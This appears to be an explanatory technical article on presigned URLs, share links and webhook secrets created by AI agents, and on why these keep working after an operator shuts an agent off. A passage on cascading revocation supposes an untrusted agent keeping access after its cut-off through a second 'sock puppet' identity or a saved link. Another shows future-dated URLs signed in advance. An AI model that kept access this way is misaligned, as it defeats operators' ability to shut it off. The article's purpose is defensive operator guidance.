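# Presigned URLs, share links and other bearer capabilities issued by an AI agent

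## What is a bearer capability, and why do AI agents create them?

A bearer capability is a link or secret that lets whoever holds it perform an action, with no check of who they are. Web services issued them long before AI agents existed. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, a World Wide Web Consortium guide for web developers, gives password-reset emails, private calendar addresses and meeting polls as examples. AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through software tools, now create such links during ordinary office work. Because the links work for anyone who holds them, they can keep working after an operator shuts the agent off.

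For example, a consultancy's agent might write a market report for a client, save it in the firm's cloud storage, obtain a download link that works for seven days, and email the link to the client. If the firm shuts the agent off on the second day and the client clicks the link on the third, the report still opens. This happens even though the shutdown worked, because the client's browser requests the report from the storage service without involving the agent.

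Whether links that still work are a problem depends on why the firm shut the agent off. If the project ended, the client should still get the report, and disabling every link would break the firm's promise to deliver it. If the agent had been sending files to the wrong people, every working link continues to expose files.

### Accounts, signatures and links

NIST, the US standards agency, warns in the *Glossary* of its digital identity guidance that many terms in the field "lack a single, consistent definition". The example of the consultancy's agent can help define the ones that matter here.

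An account is a service's record of a person or program, to which the service attaches rights. A permission is a rule that lets an account perform a specific action on a specific thing. For example, an agent's account, "report-agent", may be allowed to read and add files in the folder "Clients" but not delete them. A credential is what a person or program presents to act as an account, such as a password, a secret key or an access token, which is a string that a service issues after a login and accepts for a limited time. In most of the official definitions collected in NIST's *credential* entry, a credential binds an identity to something its owner controls. A bearer capability is not tied in this way to the person who uses it.

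A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a secret key. A service can check it to confirm that someone with the key approved that exact message, because changing even one character makes the check fail. In a shared-key scheme, the same secret makes and checks the signature. FutureSearch, a company whose research tools Claude can call, signs its upload links this way, using a method called HMAC. The server computes *s* = HMAC(*K*, *m*), where *K* is the secret and *m* is the text to protect, such as the upload's address and expiry time, and puts *s* in the link. When a request arrives, the server repeats the computation and compares the results. Cryptographers usually call *s* a message authentication code and keep "digital signature" for public-key schemes, but cloud documentation uses "signature" for both.

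In a public-key scheme, the signer uses a private key and the service checks the signature with the matching public key, so the service can verify signatures that it could not have made. Google Cloud gives an example of a signed link to a picture, cat.jpeg. The link contains the name of the algorithm (RSA with SHA-256), the account that signed it, a start time, a lifetime of 900 seconds and the signature.

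That lifetime sets the link's expiry, the moment after which the service refuses it. The example starts at 18:13:09 UTC on 26 October 2018, so it expires at 18:28:09. Revocation means ending access before the stated expiry, as the owner would have done by disabling the link at 18:20 after noticing that it led to the wrong picture. As Tennison points out, revoking a shared link affects everyone who shares it, whereas a service that checks accounts can usually withdraw one person's rights.

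Google's example is a presigned URL, which Google calls a "signed URL". It is a web address carrying a signature that authorises one storage request until a stated time. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes such links as "in essence" bearer tokens. The term comes from web login standards, where *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party that has it can use. A share link copied from an online document works in much the same way for its holders, but the document service stores the permission and the link only points to it.

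A link can also work without a signature if nobody can guess it. agent-paste.sh's *Artifact URLs* describes a publishing tool for agents where a random hostname is "the only credential a reader needs". The hostname has at least 95 bits of randomness, or about 4 × 10²⁸ possibilities. This is less than the 120 bits Tennison recommends, but still far too many possibilities to guess in practice.

Not every link an agent passes on is a bearer capability. Merge's *File transfers* describes download addresses that work only when the request also includes the customer's access key. An operator can test a link by opening it in a private browser window without logging in. If the file appears, the link is a bearer capability.

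Every case has three roles. The issuer is the agent that caused the capability to be created, the signer is the account whose key signed it, and a holder is anyone who has it and can use it. The issuer and signer are often different. At FutureSearch, for example, Claude requests the upload link but the company's server signs it, so Claude never handles the signing key. In the consultancy's case, the client is a holder, and so is any colleague the client forwards the email to.

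### Why agents issue them

One reason agents create bearer capabilities is the size of files. A language model works on a limited span of text, called its context, and whatever a tool returns normally goes into it. Many of these tools run on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside services. Tools can return plain text this way without trouble, but a PDF or a spreadsheet must first be converted to base64, an encoding that writes every three bytes as four characters and so makes the file a third larger. To send the file on, the model has to reproduce the whole string, and one wrong character can corrupt the file.

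Box's *Upload and download binary with MCP* reports that a base64 upload produced a corrupted file at 175 KB and failed entirely at 20 MB, while a signed link handled the transfer in about 30 seconds. Box, a storage company, sells the signed-link alternative, and a better model may copy longer strings correctly. But base64 still makes the data a third larger and takes up space in the context window, whichever model does the copying.

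The remedy is to keep the file out of the model's context. Box's agent calls a tool and receives a temporary link that works once. It then runs an ordinary file-transfer command in its own working environment, and the file moves directly between that environment and Box. FutureSearch's upload links last five minutes, and a 10,000-row table enters the context as a 36-character identifier. The agent both issues these links and is the first to hold them, and they expire so quickly that few will work for long after a shutdown.

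Bearer capabilities issued by AI agents have no common design. In April 2026 the Model Context Protocol project chartered a working group on file uploads because tool servers were still prompting users in prose for base64 strings or file paths. The charter lists presigned upload URLs only as an option the group may evaluate. An operator with five tool servers may therefore have to learn five sets of link lifetimes.

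Links made for people tend to stay valid longer. They let an agent deliver a result to someone who doesn't have or want an account with the storage service, as in the consultancy's case. AWS's *Document Generation MCP with AgentCore Runtime*, a published sample system, is similar. A user asks in a chat for a slide deck or an invoice. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes and executes code that produces the file, uploads it to storage and marks the job complete. When the user later asks about the job, a separate function looks it up and returns a download link to the chat, so the user can first receive the link after the agent has stopped.

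Other products do the same with different lifetimes. CustomGPT's *Download message file* generates a presigned URL that gives access to an agent-made file for one hour. The storage company Tigris offers a tool whose links last 24 hours "or however long you ask". Tigris combined uploading the file and creating the link in one tool because models do not reliably carry out several steps in the right order. This is sensible engineering, but every use of the tool creates a live link, whether or not anyone needed to share the file.

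Agents also create links to bring in collaborators. Dropbox's documentation, updated in March 2026, lists a tool that lets an agent create a shared link to a file or folder and invite up to 25 viewers by email in the same step. According to Anthropic's *Dropbox* page, the connector for Claude has tools for shared links, download links and file requests, and Claude works only with files the user can already access. This restricts what the agent can share but not who receives it.

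Microsoft's *Work IQ OneDrive reference (preview)* describes a tool that sends named people an invitation to read or edit a file. Such an invitation is not strictly a bearer capability if the service checks that whoever accepts it is the person invited. It still belongs in the same inventory because it gives an outsider access that the agent initiated.

Box's *Available tools* shows that an agent can read, copy and upload files by default, but an administrator must turn on the tools that create shared links, invite collaborators or issue single-use transfer links. Box evidently regards these tools as risky.

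Tennison's guide explains the appeal of open links for group work. Someone arranging a meeting between several organisations may not know who should attend, and a link lets one contact in each pass it to the right colleagues. The organiser never has to collect names, but therefore has no list of who has the link when it is time to end access.

The last reason agents create bearer capabilities is to receive callbacks. Some tasks run for hours, and an agent waiting on another service can keep a connection open, check repeatedly whether the work is done, or give the service an address where it can send updates. This address is a webhook, which one service uses to accept messages from another, often about events.

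*Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A*, from the A2A Project's 2025 documentation of its agent communication protocol, describes how an agent sends task updates to a webhook. The requesting agent supplies the webhook address, can add a secret token, and states how the sender must authenticate itself. When the task finishes, fails or needs input, the agent doing the work posts a message to that address and includes the token. The receiver checks the token and the sender's credentials, then fetches the full result.

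The sender can prove where a message came from by signing it with a webhook signing secret, which it shares with the receiver, or with a private key, in which case the receiver checks the signature against the sender's published public keys. If the receiver requires a valid signature, knowing the address is not enough to get a message accepted. When a shared secret is used, that secret is the bearer capability, and the other party keeps a copy after the requesting agent has gone.

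There is less documentation of agents creating callbacks by themselves than of agents creating links. In OpenAI's *Session webhooks*, the developer sets up the address and stores the signing secret. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) group responsible for callbacks is still defining a standard mechanism, and programs that use MCP learn of changes by polling or holding a connection open.

### Six acts that people call "revoking the agent"

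The cut-off is the moment when the operator ends the agent's own access. Operators try to do this in several ways that differ in what they change, and they may believe they have ended the access when they have not.

| Act | What it changes | For the consultancy's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping its process | The running program ends | The firm shuts down the machine on which the agent runs |
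| Revoking its access token | A service refuses a token that it issued earlier | The storage service rejects the agent's current token |
| Ending its session | A period of work or of signed-in access closes | The firm closes the task in which the agent wrote the report |
| Removing its permissions | The account remains but loses rights | report-agent can sign in but can no longer read "Clients" |
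| Disabling its account | The account remains but nobody can use it until an administrator restores it | report-agent can no longer sign in |
| Deleting its account | The service removes the record itself | report-agent no longer exists |

Stopping the agent's process does the least, on its own, to cut off access, even though it is the step that most resembles switching the agent off. The agent's token is usually a bearer token too, so a second copy of the program, or a thief, can keep using it until it expires or the operator revokes it.

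"Session" has two meanings. On an agent platform, it is a stretch of work with its own history, while at a cloud provider it is the period during which temporary credentials are valid. Closing one does not necessarily close the other or stop the program. According to OpenAI's documentation, deleting an agent session "does not stop provider compute", meaning the machines on which the agent's commands run. The deletion also triggers no webhook message, so a system that relies on those messages to shut the machines down will not receive one.

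An agent often has no account of its own, which the two actions on accounts require. Microsoft's OneDrive tools work in the signed-in user's personal storage, and Box ties each transfer link to the user's login session. In these cases, disabling "the agent's account" would lock an employee out, so the operator has to act on the connection between the agent and the employee's account.

The instructions for taking down AWS's sample system give one command to destroy the agent and another to destroy the storage, the delivery network and the function that hands out download links. If an operator runs only the first, users can still request links to the documents the agent finished, until the storage deletes the files after seven days.

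## What decides whether a capability dies with its issuer?

An operator can't collect the copies of a link that holders already have, so ending access means making the service refuse the link. Mendelsohn (2014), in *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD*, compared the web with Unix, where programs reach files through handles that only the operating system can open or close. A web address is plain text, and copies of it end up in places such as server logs. To make the service refuse a link, an operator needs to know what the service checks when a request arrives.

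### The checks at the moment of use

The simplest check is expiry. Nobody can change a signed link's deadline without making a new link. If a link only points to a database entry, the service stores the deadline there and can change it later.

A signed link also stops working when the service stops accepting the key used to sign it, even if the link's own deadline has not passed. Temporary keys expire at a set time, while permanent keys work until somebody deletes, disables or replaces them.

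Designers disagree about whether a signed request should stay valid after its signer loses the right to approve it. Rissanen and Seitz (2008), in *Context Dependent Revocation in Delegated XACML*, faced this choice for XACML, a standard language for writing access rules. A service could check the rights an administrator had when he wrote a rule, or the rights he has when someone relies on it. Rissanen and Seitz chose the first option because they wanted a rule to stay valid after the administrator leaves.

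An Amazon S3 presigned URL works only if the signer still has sufficient authorisation when the service processes the request, according to AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025). Checking at the time of use suits an operator who has caught an agent sending files to the wrong people, because removing the agent's permissions also disables its URLs. If the agent has only finished its job, checking at the time of issue is better for its clients, because their links don't stop working when its permissions are removed.

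A link without a signature works as long as the service's table has an entry for it. Tennison cites Flickr's guest passes for private photographs, which the owner could view and expire on a history page. Watson (2014), commenting on a draft of the same guide, wanted every capability link to work this way, with the address being only "a pointer to an action pre-stored on the server".

Finally, a link works only while its file exists. Deleting the file disables every link to it, but also takes the file away from everyone who reaches it by other means.

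### Three kinds of capability and one rule

The checks that apply to a link depend on how the agent made it. If the agent signs with its own credential, it is both issuer and signer, and the service checks the agent's key whenever someone opens the link. The security company WithSecure tested this on AWS in *Pre-signed at your service* and found that a presigned URL stopped working once the tester deleted the user account that had signed it.

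The signature may instead come from a key that belongs to the storage itself or to another account, such as that of the server that signs FutureSearch's upload links. Later checks then don't involve the agent's account. For example, WithSecure's *Delete and ReSAStore* explains that some Azure links remain valid until they expire or someone regenerates the key that signed them.

A share link depends on a record in the document service, so disabling the agent's account ends access only if the service also removes or ignores the records that account created.

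Some links combine a signature with a record. An Azure link can refer to a stored access policy, which holds the expiry time and the permissions. Deleting the policy invalidates every link that refers to it, according to Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies*.

The same rule covers all of these. A link works at a given moment only if every check that applies to it passes. If *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ are the times at which each applicable check first fails, then access ends at

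*T* = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

Suppose the consultancy's agent creates three links to the same report on day 0, one of each kind. The firm disables the agent's account on day 2, which also disables the agent's key. It replaces the storage account's key every 30 days and deletes old reports on day 90.

| Check | Signed with the agent's key | Signed with the storage account's key | Share link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
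| Expiry | Day 7 | Day 7 | None set |
| Signing key | Fails on day 2 | Fails on day 30 | No key |
| Signer's permission | Fails on day 2 | No separate check | No signer |
| Stored record | No record | No record | Fails when someone deletes the record |
| File | Fails on day 90 | Fails on day 90 | Fails on day 90 |
| Access ends | Day 2 | Day 7 | Day 90, unless someone deletes the record first |

For the link signed with the agent's key, *T* = min(7, 2, 2, 90) = 2, so it dies with its issuer. For the link signed with the storage account's key, *T* = min(7, 30, 90) = 7, and nothing the firm did to the agent affects it. The share link lasts longest because the agent set no deadline and nobody has looked for the record.

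The firm could end the second link early, on day 2, by replacing the storage account's key, but this would also break everything else that relies on the key. Microsoft's *Use stored access policies to delegate access to Azure Storage* warns that developers must then update every application that used the old key.

Access that ends under this rule may later resume. WithSecure notes that removing the signer's role stops one type of Azure link, but restoring the role makes the link work again. An operator who suspends an account's permissions during an investigation and restores them afterwards may therefore make every unexpired link work again. Deleting the key or the record avoids this.

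### Why the issuer and the signer must be told apart

The link the agent issued kept working after the agent was gone because it was signed with the storage account's key, not the agent's. An operator who reviews only the agent's account will miss such links because they don't depend on that account's keys or permissions.

The mismatch can also break legitimate work. If an agent signs links with an employee's key, the links fail when the employee leaves and the firm deletes the key, even though the agent is still running and its clients still need the files. In WithSecure's AWS tests, stopping links signed under a role meant revoking all the role's current sessions, which could disrupt other services using that role. The operator can limit the disruption by revoking only sessions that began before a chosen time.

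A colleague who reads "we revoked the agent's link" can't tell which links stopped working or for how long. The operator may have deleted the signer's key, which ends every link made with that key. Or the operator may have removed the signer's permission to read the folder "Clients". If the service checks permissions at use, this stops the signer's links to that folder until someone restores the permission. The operator may also have deleted one share record, which leaves any other link to the same file unaffected. An incident log should name the thing removed, as in "deleted key 3 of account link-signer at 12:04".

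### Cascading revocation in databases

Database researchers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when users began to pass permissions to one another without going through a central administrator. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a solution for System R, an experimental database at IBM. A user who creates a table there can grant others the right to read or change it, and can add a "grant option" that lets the recipient pass the right on.

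Suppose A creates a table of employees and grants X all rights to it with the grant option. X then grants all rights to Y. If A now revokes X's rights, Y loses access too, which is called cascading revocation. Griffiths and Wade define the result of a revocation as the state the database would have reached if the revoked grant had never occurred. Without A's grant, X would have had no rights to pass on, so X's grant to Y would have failed.

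Deciding what to revoke becomes harder when X has several sources for the same right. In one of their examples, A lets X read and insert rows at time 15, and B lets X read and delete rows at time 20. X passes all three rights to Y at time 25. At time 30, C also lets X read and delete rows. When B revokes its grant at time 35, Y keeps the rights to read and insert, because A granted them to X before X passed them on. Y loses the right to delete, because X's only remaining source for it is C's grant, which came after X passed the right to Y.

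The times also stop X and Y from keeping a right by granting it to each other. If the system let X keep a right whenever X had another source for it, X could grant the right to Y and have Y grant it back. Each would then appear to have a source other than A, and A could never revoke the right from either. Y's grant to X can't support X's grant to Y because it came later.

If the consultancy's agent signs a link with its own credential, the link behaves much like a cascading grant, since the client's access ends when the agent's does. The other two kinds of link don't cascade by default. System R could trace the consequences of a revocation because it stored each grant's grantor. But a signature made by a shared server identifies the server's key, so the storage service may have nothing that connects the link to the agent.

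A client who holds two links to the same report keeps access if the firm cancels only one. The same can happen in UCAN, a scheme in which programs pass on signed permissions. According to its revocation specification, revoking one permission doesn't guarantee the end of access if the holder can build another valid chain of permissions.

Griffiths and Wade noticed that this could frustrate an owner, because A cannot see X's other sources and so cannot predict whether Y will keep access. They proposed letting A attach a label to a grant. When A revokes that grant, the system removes everything X passed on under the label. Another source of the same rights prevents this only if it gave X the same labelled grant.

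System R also shows that a revocation can take effect late. It determined a user's rights to a table once per transaction (a group of commands that the database treats as a unit) and kept the result until the transaction ended, so a revocation made partway through had no effect until then. In the earliest-failure rule, *t* is therefore the time when the service acts on a change, which may be later than when the operator makes it.

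### When cascading is the wrong answer

An operator doesn't always want a cascade. Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* contrasts an employee who moves to another position with a user who has abused his rights. It makes sense to keep the permissions the employee gave to others and delete those the abuser gave. An agent whose project has ended resembles the employee.

Hagström, Jajodia, Parisi-Presicce and Wijesekera published a classification in 2001 that separates such cases. It defines eight revocation schemes, based on three choices with two options each.

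| Choice | Options | Effect when a firm revokes an agent's rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propagation | Local or global | Local spares the people to whom the agent passed access; global removes their access too |
| Dominance | Weak or strong | Weak spares rights the agent received from others; strong also removes them if those others depend on the firm for their authority |
| Resilience | Delete or negative | Delete removes the grant; negative keeps it but adds a rule that blocks it |

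*Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) describes how weak local and weak global deletes work. In a weak local delete, the system deletes the firm's grant to the agent. If the agent thereby loses the right to pass access on, the system also deletes every grant the agent made and reissues it in the firm's name, so the client notices no change. In a weak global delete, the system reissues nothing and repeats the deletion for everyone further down the chain who loses the right to delegate.

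A negative revocation suits an investigation because the firm can lift the block to restore the earlier state. Restoration is useful when the firm intends it, unlike the accidental revival of Azure links.

The consultancy needs a weak local delete when a project ends, but disabling an account doesn't perform one. If the agent signed the links, disabling its key also removes the client's access. If another account signed them, the client keeps access, but nobody has reviewed the links or taken responsibility for them. The consultancy has to create new links under a signer it intends to keep, send them to the client, and only then disable the old ones. It may not know everyone who needs a new link.

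The argument for cascading revocation is strongest when the operator distrusts the agent. In *Delegation technologies*, a discussion connected with a task force on delegating authority to AI agents, Karp (2026) says that an operator who revokes a permission must also revoke everything downstream of it. Otherwise a program could keep its access by passing it to a second identity that it controls, a "sock puppet". With bearer links, it wouldn't need the second identity. An agent that saved a copy of a link signed by another account can still open it after its own access is revoked, provided its process is still running somewhere. Reissuing is compatible with Karp's rule, because the old permissions end and the firm decides which ones to replace.

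One fault in the classification is that the effect of a revocation can depend on timing. Cramer and Casini describe a case in which A gives access to both B and C, and B is about to grant the same access to C. C keeps access if A makes a strong global delete against B before B's grant, but if the grant comes first, C loses all access, including what A gave directly. In such a system, an agent that keeps granting access while its operator is revoking could cut off people the operator meant to leave alone.

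### What the W3C draft advises

In February 2014, the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the first public draft of the guide that Tennison edited. It advised developers not to use capability links by default, because such links are "only secure in tightly controlled circumstances". The later published version dropped this sentence and says that its recommended precautions will be adequate in many cases.

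The draft advises that links should expire. A server should answer an expired link with the error "404 Not Found" or "410 Gone". To return 410, the service has to keep track of its old links, which takes more work but prevents it from reusing an address for something else.

Short lifetimes don't prevent all misuse of a link, and they may add other risks. Tennison's published version notes that a motivated attacker could still intercept and use a password-reset link that expires after 15 minutes. Meijer (2014) objected to the advice to keep lifetimes short. If a link allows very little, asking its user to log in again with a more powerful credential may be riskier than leaving the link valid. The same applies to an agent that has to renew a client's link every hour, since the agent must keep a credential that can create links.

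Participants in Karp's discussion disagreed about whether timeouts could replace explicit revocation. Matt Rice argued that a revocation command may never arrive if the network fails, but a permission that lapses unless its owner keeps renewing it will still end. Karp replied that timeouts don't help an owner who wants to end access sooner. An operator needs both, so that links somebody finds can be revoked early and the rest still expire.

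The draft says that the person who granted access through a link must be able to withdraw that access if the link leaks. It suggests creating a separate link for each recipient, so that the owner can cancel one without affecting the others. This works well when each link has its own record. If one key signs all the links and the only way to cancel a link is to disable the key, cancelling one cancels them all.

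The draft also assumes that the person who granted access is still there to withdraw it, but after a cut-off, the agent that issued the link is gone. Rissanen and Seitz deal with this by tying the right to revoke to the administrator's current position. An administrator can revoke any rule that he could have issued himself, whoever wrote it, but he loses that right when he leaves the position, even for rules he wrote.

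## When does an Amazon S3 presigned URL stop working?

A presigned URL for Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, stops working at its stated expiry. It stops earlier if the credentials that signed it expire, if someone disables them, or if their owner loses permission to make the request. An operator can therefore cut off S3 links without finding them, by disabling the credentials or removing the owner's permission. However, agents on AWS often sign with temporary credentials, which can keep working after the agent's machine has shut down and even after the user who obtained them no longer exists.

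### How a program builds the URL

S3 keeps files, which AWS calls objects, in containers called buckets. A presigned URL carries its signature in the query string, the part after the question mark. Programs compute the signature with a published method called Signature Version 4. AWS's *Authenticating Requests* gives an example of sharing the file test.txt, from a bucket called examplebucket, for 24 hours from midnight UTC on 24 May 2013.

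The program first writes out the future request in a fixed format, so that it and AWS will sign exactly the same text. This is the canonical request, and AWS specifies six parts, separated by line breaks:

1. the method, which is GET for reading a file
2. the path, /test.txt
3. the query parameters, except the signature itself
4. the headers that the signature covers, here only the bucket's host name
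5. the names of those headers, here "host"
6. a hash of the content, which a presigned URL replaces with the fixed text UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD

The query parameters in the third part identify the signer and set the deadline.

| Parameter | Value in the example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-Amz-Algorithm | AWS4-HMAC-SHA256 | The signing method |
| X-Amz-Credential | AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE/20130524/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request | The ID of the signer's key, then the date, region and service |
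| X-Amz-Date | 20130524T000000Z | The time at which the lifetime starts |
| X-Amz-Expires | 86400 | The lifetime in seconds |
| X-Amz-SignedHeaders | host | The headers that the signature covers |

Next, the program computes a SHA-256 hash of the canonical request, a 64-character value that changes if any part of the request changes. In the example, it begins 3bfa2928. The program then puts the hash into a shorter text called the string to sign, which has four lines: the name of the signing method, the time, the date with the region and service, and the hash.

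The program doesn't sign this text with the secret key directly. It derives a narrower key in four steps, using the HMAC function that FutureSearch also uses for its upload links:

*k*₁ = HMAC("AWS4" + *secret key*, "20130524")

*k*₂ = HMAC(*k*₁, "us-east-1")

*k*₃ = HMAC(*k*₂, "s3")

*k*₄ = HMAC(*k*₃, "aws4_request")

Someone who stole *k*₄ could sign S3 requests dated 24 May 2013 in that region, but couldn't derive the secret key from it. The signature is HMAC(*k*₄, *string to sign*), which in the example begins aeeed9bb. The program adds it to the URL as the last parameter, X-Amz-Signature.

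When someone opens the URL, AWS uses the key ID to find the matching secret key and checks the signature. A client can't extend the URL's lifetime from one day to seven by changing 86400 seconds to 604800, because the lifetime is part of the canonical request, which the signature covers.

The signature covers the file's name but not its contents. If the consultancy replaces report.pdf with a different file of the same name, an unexpired link to the old report opens the new one. Upload links are riskier. According to AWS, an upload through a presigned URL replaces any existing file with that name, and the holder can use the URL repeatedly until it expires. A holder could therefore overwrite a finished report after the agent that issued the link has stopped running.

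### Signing happens on the agent's side

The agent can do all of this without contacting AWS. AWS therefore has no list of presigned URLs, and it says that customers can't limit their creation, only what the URLs can do. WithSecure looked in AWS's logs for a record of a URL's creation but found only records of its use, and only when optional logging was switched on.

An agent can sign a URL for a request it has no permission to make, because AWS plays no part in the signing. S3 checks the signer's permissions each time someone opens the URL, so the URL fails at first but should start working if an administrator grants the missing permission before the URL expires.

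A signer can also set X-Amz-Date to a future time. S3 rejects the URL if it is used too early, but AWS confirms that it can work once that time arrives, provided the credentials are still valid. An agent with a permanent key could sign ten URLs in one afternoon, one for each of the next ten weeks, all within the seven-day limit. If an operator left the key active and waited a week for the links to expire, nine of the ten would not have expired. Temporary credentials largely prevent this because they expire within hours.

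### The signer's permissions count, not the holder's

AWS controls permissions through Identity and Access Management (IAM). An IAM user is an account that can have permanent keys. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited period, called a role session, using temporary credentials. Documents called policies contain the rules for both.

S3 treats a presigned request as a request from the signer. According to AWS, it can be blocked by the policies attached to the user or role, any extra limits on the session, the bucket's policy, or the rules the organisation applies to all its accounts.

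S3 applies network rules to the address the request comes from. If the consultancy lets its agent's account reach S3 only from the office network, a client who opens the agent's link at home gets an error. This restriction can protect a bucket whose files should never leave the firm, but it makes presigned URLs useless for outside clients unless the firm knows their network addresses.

An agent can also obtain URLs that it didn't sign. AWS Lambda runs short programs, called functions, on machines that AWS manages. An agent with the right permission can ask Lambda for a function's code and receive a presigned URL that lasts ten minutes. Lambda signs this URL itself, and AWS notes that network conditions on the requesting user don't apply to it. The link should therefore keep working for its full ten minutes even if the agent loses its permissions.

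### How long each kind of credential lets a URL last

A program can give a presigned URL any lifetime from one second to seven days (604,800 seconds). AWS attributes the upper limit to the derived signing key, which is valid for at most seven days. Only a URL signed with a permanent key can last that long, because one signed with temporary credentials stops working no later than the credentials do.

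For example, an agent might begin a one-hour role session at 09:00 and sign a link at 09:50 with a requested lifetime of seven days. The link stops working at 10:00, when the session expires, although its URL still contains the requested lifetime of 604800 seconds.

| Credentials used to sign | Longest life of the URL |
| --- | --- |
| Permanent key of an IAM user | 7 days |
| Role session started with AssumeRole, the usual command for taking on a role | 1 hour by default |
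| Role of an EC2 machine, a virtual computer rented from AWS | About 6 hours |
| Role of a container in Amazon's container service | Usually 1 to 6 hours |

These figures come from AWS's current guide to presigned URLs. AWS says an administrator can raise the one-hour default for a role to as much as 12 hours. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a default of 12 hours and a maximum of 36, but it covers all temporary credentials, including those that don't come from a role. To find out how long a link can last, an operator should check how the agent got its credentials rather than rely on a general figure.

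A URL signed with temporary credentials has to include the X-Amz-Security-Token parameter. If that parameter is missing, the signer used a permanent key, and the link may last for days.

A link's lifetime is less predictable when Lambda creates it. According to AWS's *Why does the presigned URL for my Amazon S3 bucket expire*, services that take on a role, such as Lambda, don't always follow the role's session settings. In the comments, one developer who wanted five days reports that links from a Lambda function failed after 12 to 14 hours. Another reports asking for a year and getting about 12 hours. Two comments are weak evidence for a general limit, but they show that a link can expire much sooner than its creator requested.

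The consultancy has promised its client a link that works for seven days, so its agent must be signing with a permanent key. AWS advises customers to use only temporary credentials. The firm could follow that advice and break its promise, or it could keep a permanent key where a language model can access it. Leaking that key would do much more harm than leaking a temporary credential.

One commenter avoided the choice by giving recipients a link to a small function instead of to S3. The function checks a signed expiry date, creates a fresh presigned URL and redirects the visitor to it. Another commenter objected that giving new URLs to people with expired ones defeats the purpose of expiry. That would be true if the function ignored the date, but its author says the code verifies it. More importantly for an operator, the function now signs the URLs, so cutting off the agent no longer affects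 the links. Ending them early means changing or removing the function.

### Downloads already in progress

S3 checks the expiry when a request arrives, not while it sends the file. AWS says that a large download started a minute before the deadline continues past it. If the connection drops and the client tries to restart after the deadline, the new request fails.

AWS says that a running download continues after the URL expires, but doesn't say what happens to it when a key is disabled. S3 also evaluates permissions when it receives a request, so disabling a key probably doesn't interrupt a running download either. After a leak, an operator should assume that anyone who started downloading a file before the cut-off received all of it. A program that fetches a large file in several pieces is easier to stop, since it sends a new request for each piece.

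### What WithSecure found when it removed the signer

Robert de Jager of WithSecure tested what happens to presigned URLs when an administrator responds to an intrusion. The sample logs in his article date from January to March 2023. He ran three tests relevant to when a URL stops working.

In the first, he created a URL on an EC2 machine that had permission to read a bucket through a role. He then terminated the machine, which deletes it permanently. The URL still opened the file from outside, and access lasted between 6 and 6.5 hours in all. The machine had only computed the URL's signature, using credentials that belonged to a role session, and AWS doesn't end that session when the machine is terminated.

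In the second test, the URL stopped working when he deleted the IAM user who had signed it.

The third test also began with an IAM user, but the user assumed a role and signed the URL with the role's temporary credentials. After De Jager deleted the user, the URL kept working for an hour. AWS had issued the credentials to the role session, so S3 checked the role's permissions without checking whether the user still existed.

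De Jager doesn't say how often he repeated each test or how soon after signing he terminated the machine. One URL in his sample logs has a requested lifetime of 21,599 seconds, one second short of six hours, so the access that lasted longer than that must have come from a URL with a different setting. These gaps matter little for the main finding, because all three results match AWS's current documentation, which lists limits of about six hours for EC2 credentials and one hour for an assumed role, and states that a URL stops working when someone deletes the credential behind it. The one-hour result would have been longer if the administrator had configured longer sessions.

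The third result is probably the most troublesome for an operator. A link made through a role still works after the operator deletes the agent's user account, even though the deletion looks final and the account no longer appears in the console. The table shows the effect of each common action, combining WithSecure's results with AWS's rules.

| Act | URL signed with a user's permanent key | URL signed in a role session |
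| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping the agent's machine | Keeps working | Keeps working until the credentials expire |
| Deactivating the user's key | Stops | Keeps working until the credentials expire |
| Deleting the user | Stops | Keeps working until the credentials expire |
| Denying the signer access to the file | Stops | Stops |
| Denying sessions issued before a given time | Keeps working | Stops if its session began before that time |

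### Disabling a key or removing a permission

Deactivating a permanent key disables every URL signed with it, along with everything else that uses the key. If the consultancy's invoicing program shares the agent's key, invoicing stops too. A user can have more than one key, and links signed with the others still work.

AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* explains that an administrator can reactivate a deactivated key but can't restore a deleted one. It therefore makes sense to deactivate the key first, see which programs fail, and delete it later. But reactivating the key to repair the invoicing program will probably also make any of the agent's unexpired links work again, so the firm should give that program a new key instead.

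Removing a permission is more selective, because the firm can take away the agent's right to read "Clients" without affecting its other work. AWS warns that this affects every matching request by that user or role, so the agent's own reads of "Clients" fail along with the clients' downloads. If the link was made through a role, the operator has to change the role's permissions, because S3 doesn't check those of the user who assumed the role.

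Deleting the policy attached to the agent's role may not disable the links, because the bucket can have its own policy. If the bucket policy also allows that role to read "Clients", the links still open. AWS therefore tells administrators to add an explicit denial, which overrides any permission that another policy gives. AWS supplies a ready-made policy called AWSDenyAll for cutting off a user or role completely.

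An operator who doesn't know who signed a leaked link can block it with a bucket policy that refuses requests carrying their signature in the URL rather than in a header. This stops every presigned URL for the bucket, whoever signed it. It also stops employees from uploading or downloading files through the S3 web console, which uses presigned URLs, and AWS notes that the policy can break copying between regions unless it includes an exception. A less disruptive policy refuses only signatures older than a chosen age.

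### Revoking role sessions

AWS's console has a "Revoke active sessions" button for each role, but the name is slightly misleading. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them, and that they remain valid until they expire. However, an administrator can make them useless, because AWS evaluates their permissions on every request.

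AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches a policy named AWSRevokeOlderSessions to a role. The policy denies every action if the credentials' issue time, aws:TokenIssueTime, is earlier than a stated time, so presigned URLs made with those credentials stop working too. If someone deletes the policy before the credentials expire, they regain their permissions and their presigned URLs can work again. The policy should stay in place at least until the longest possible session has ended.

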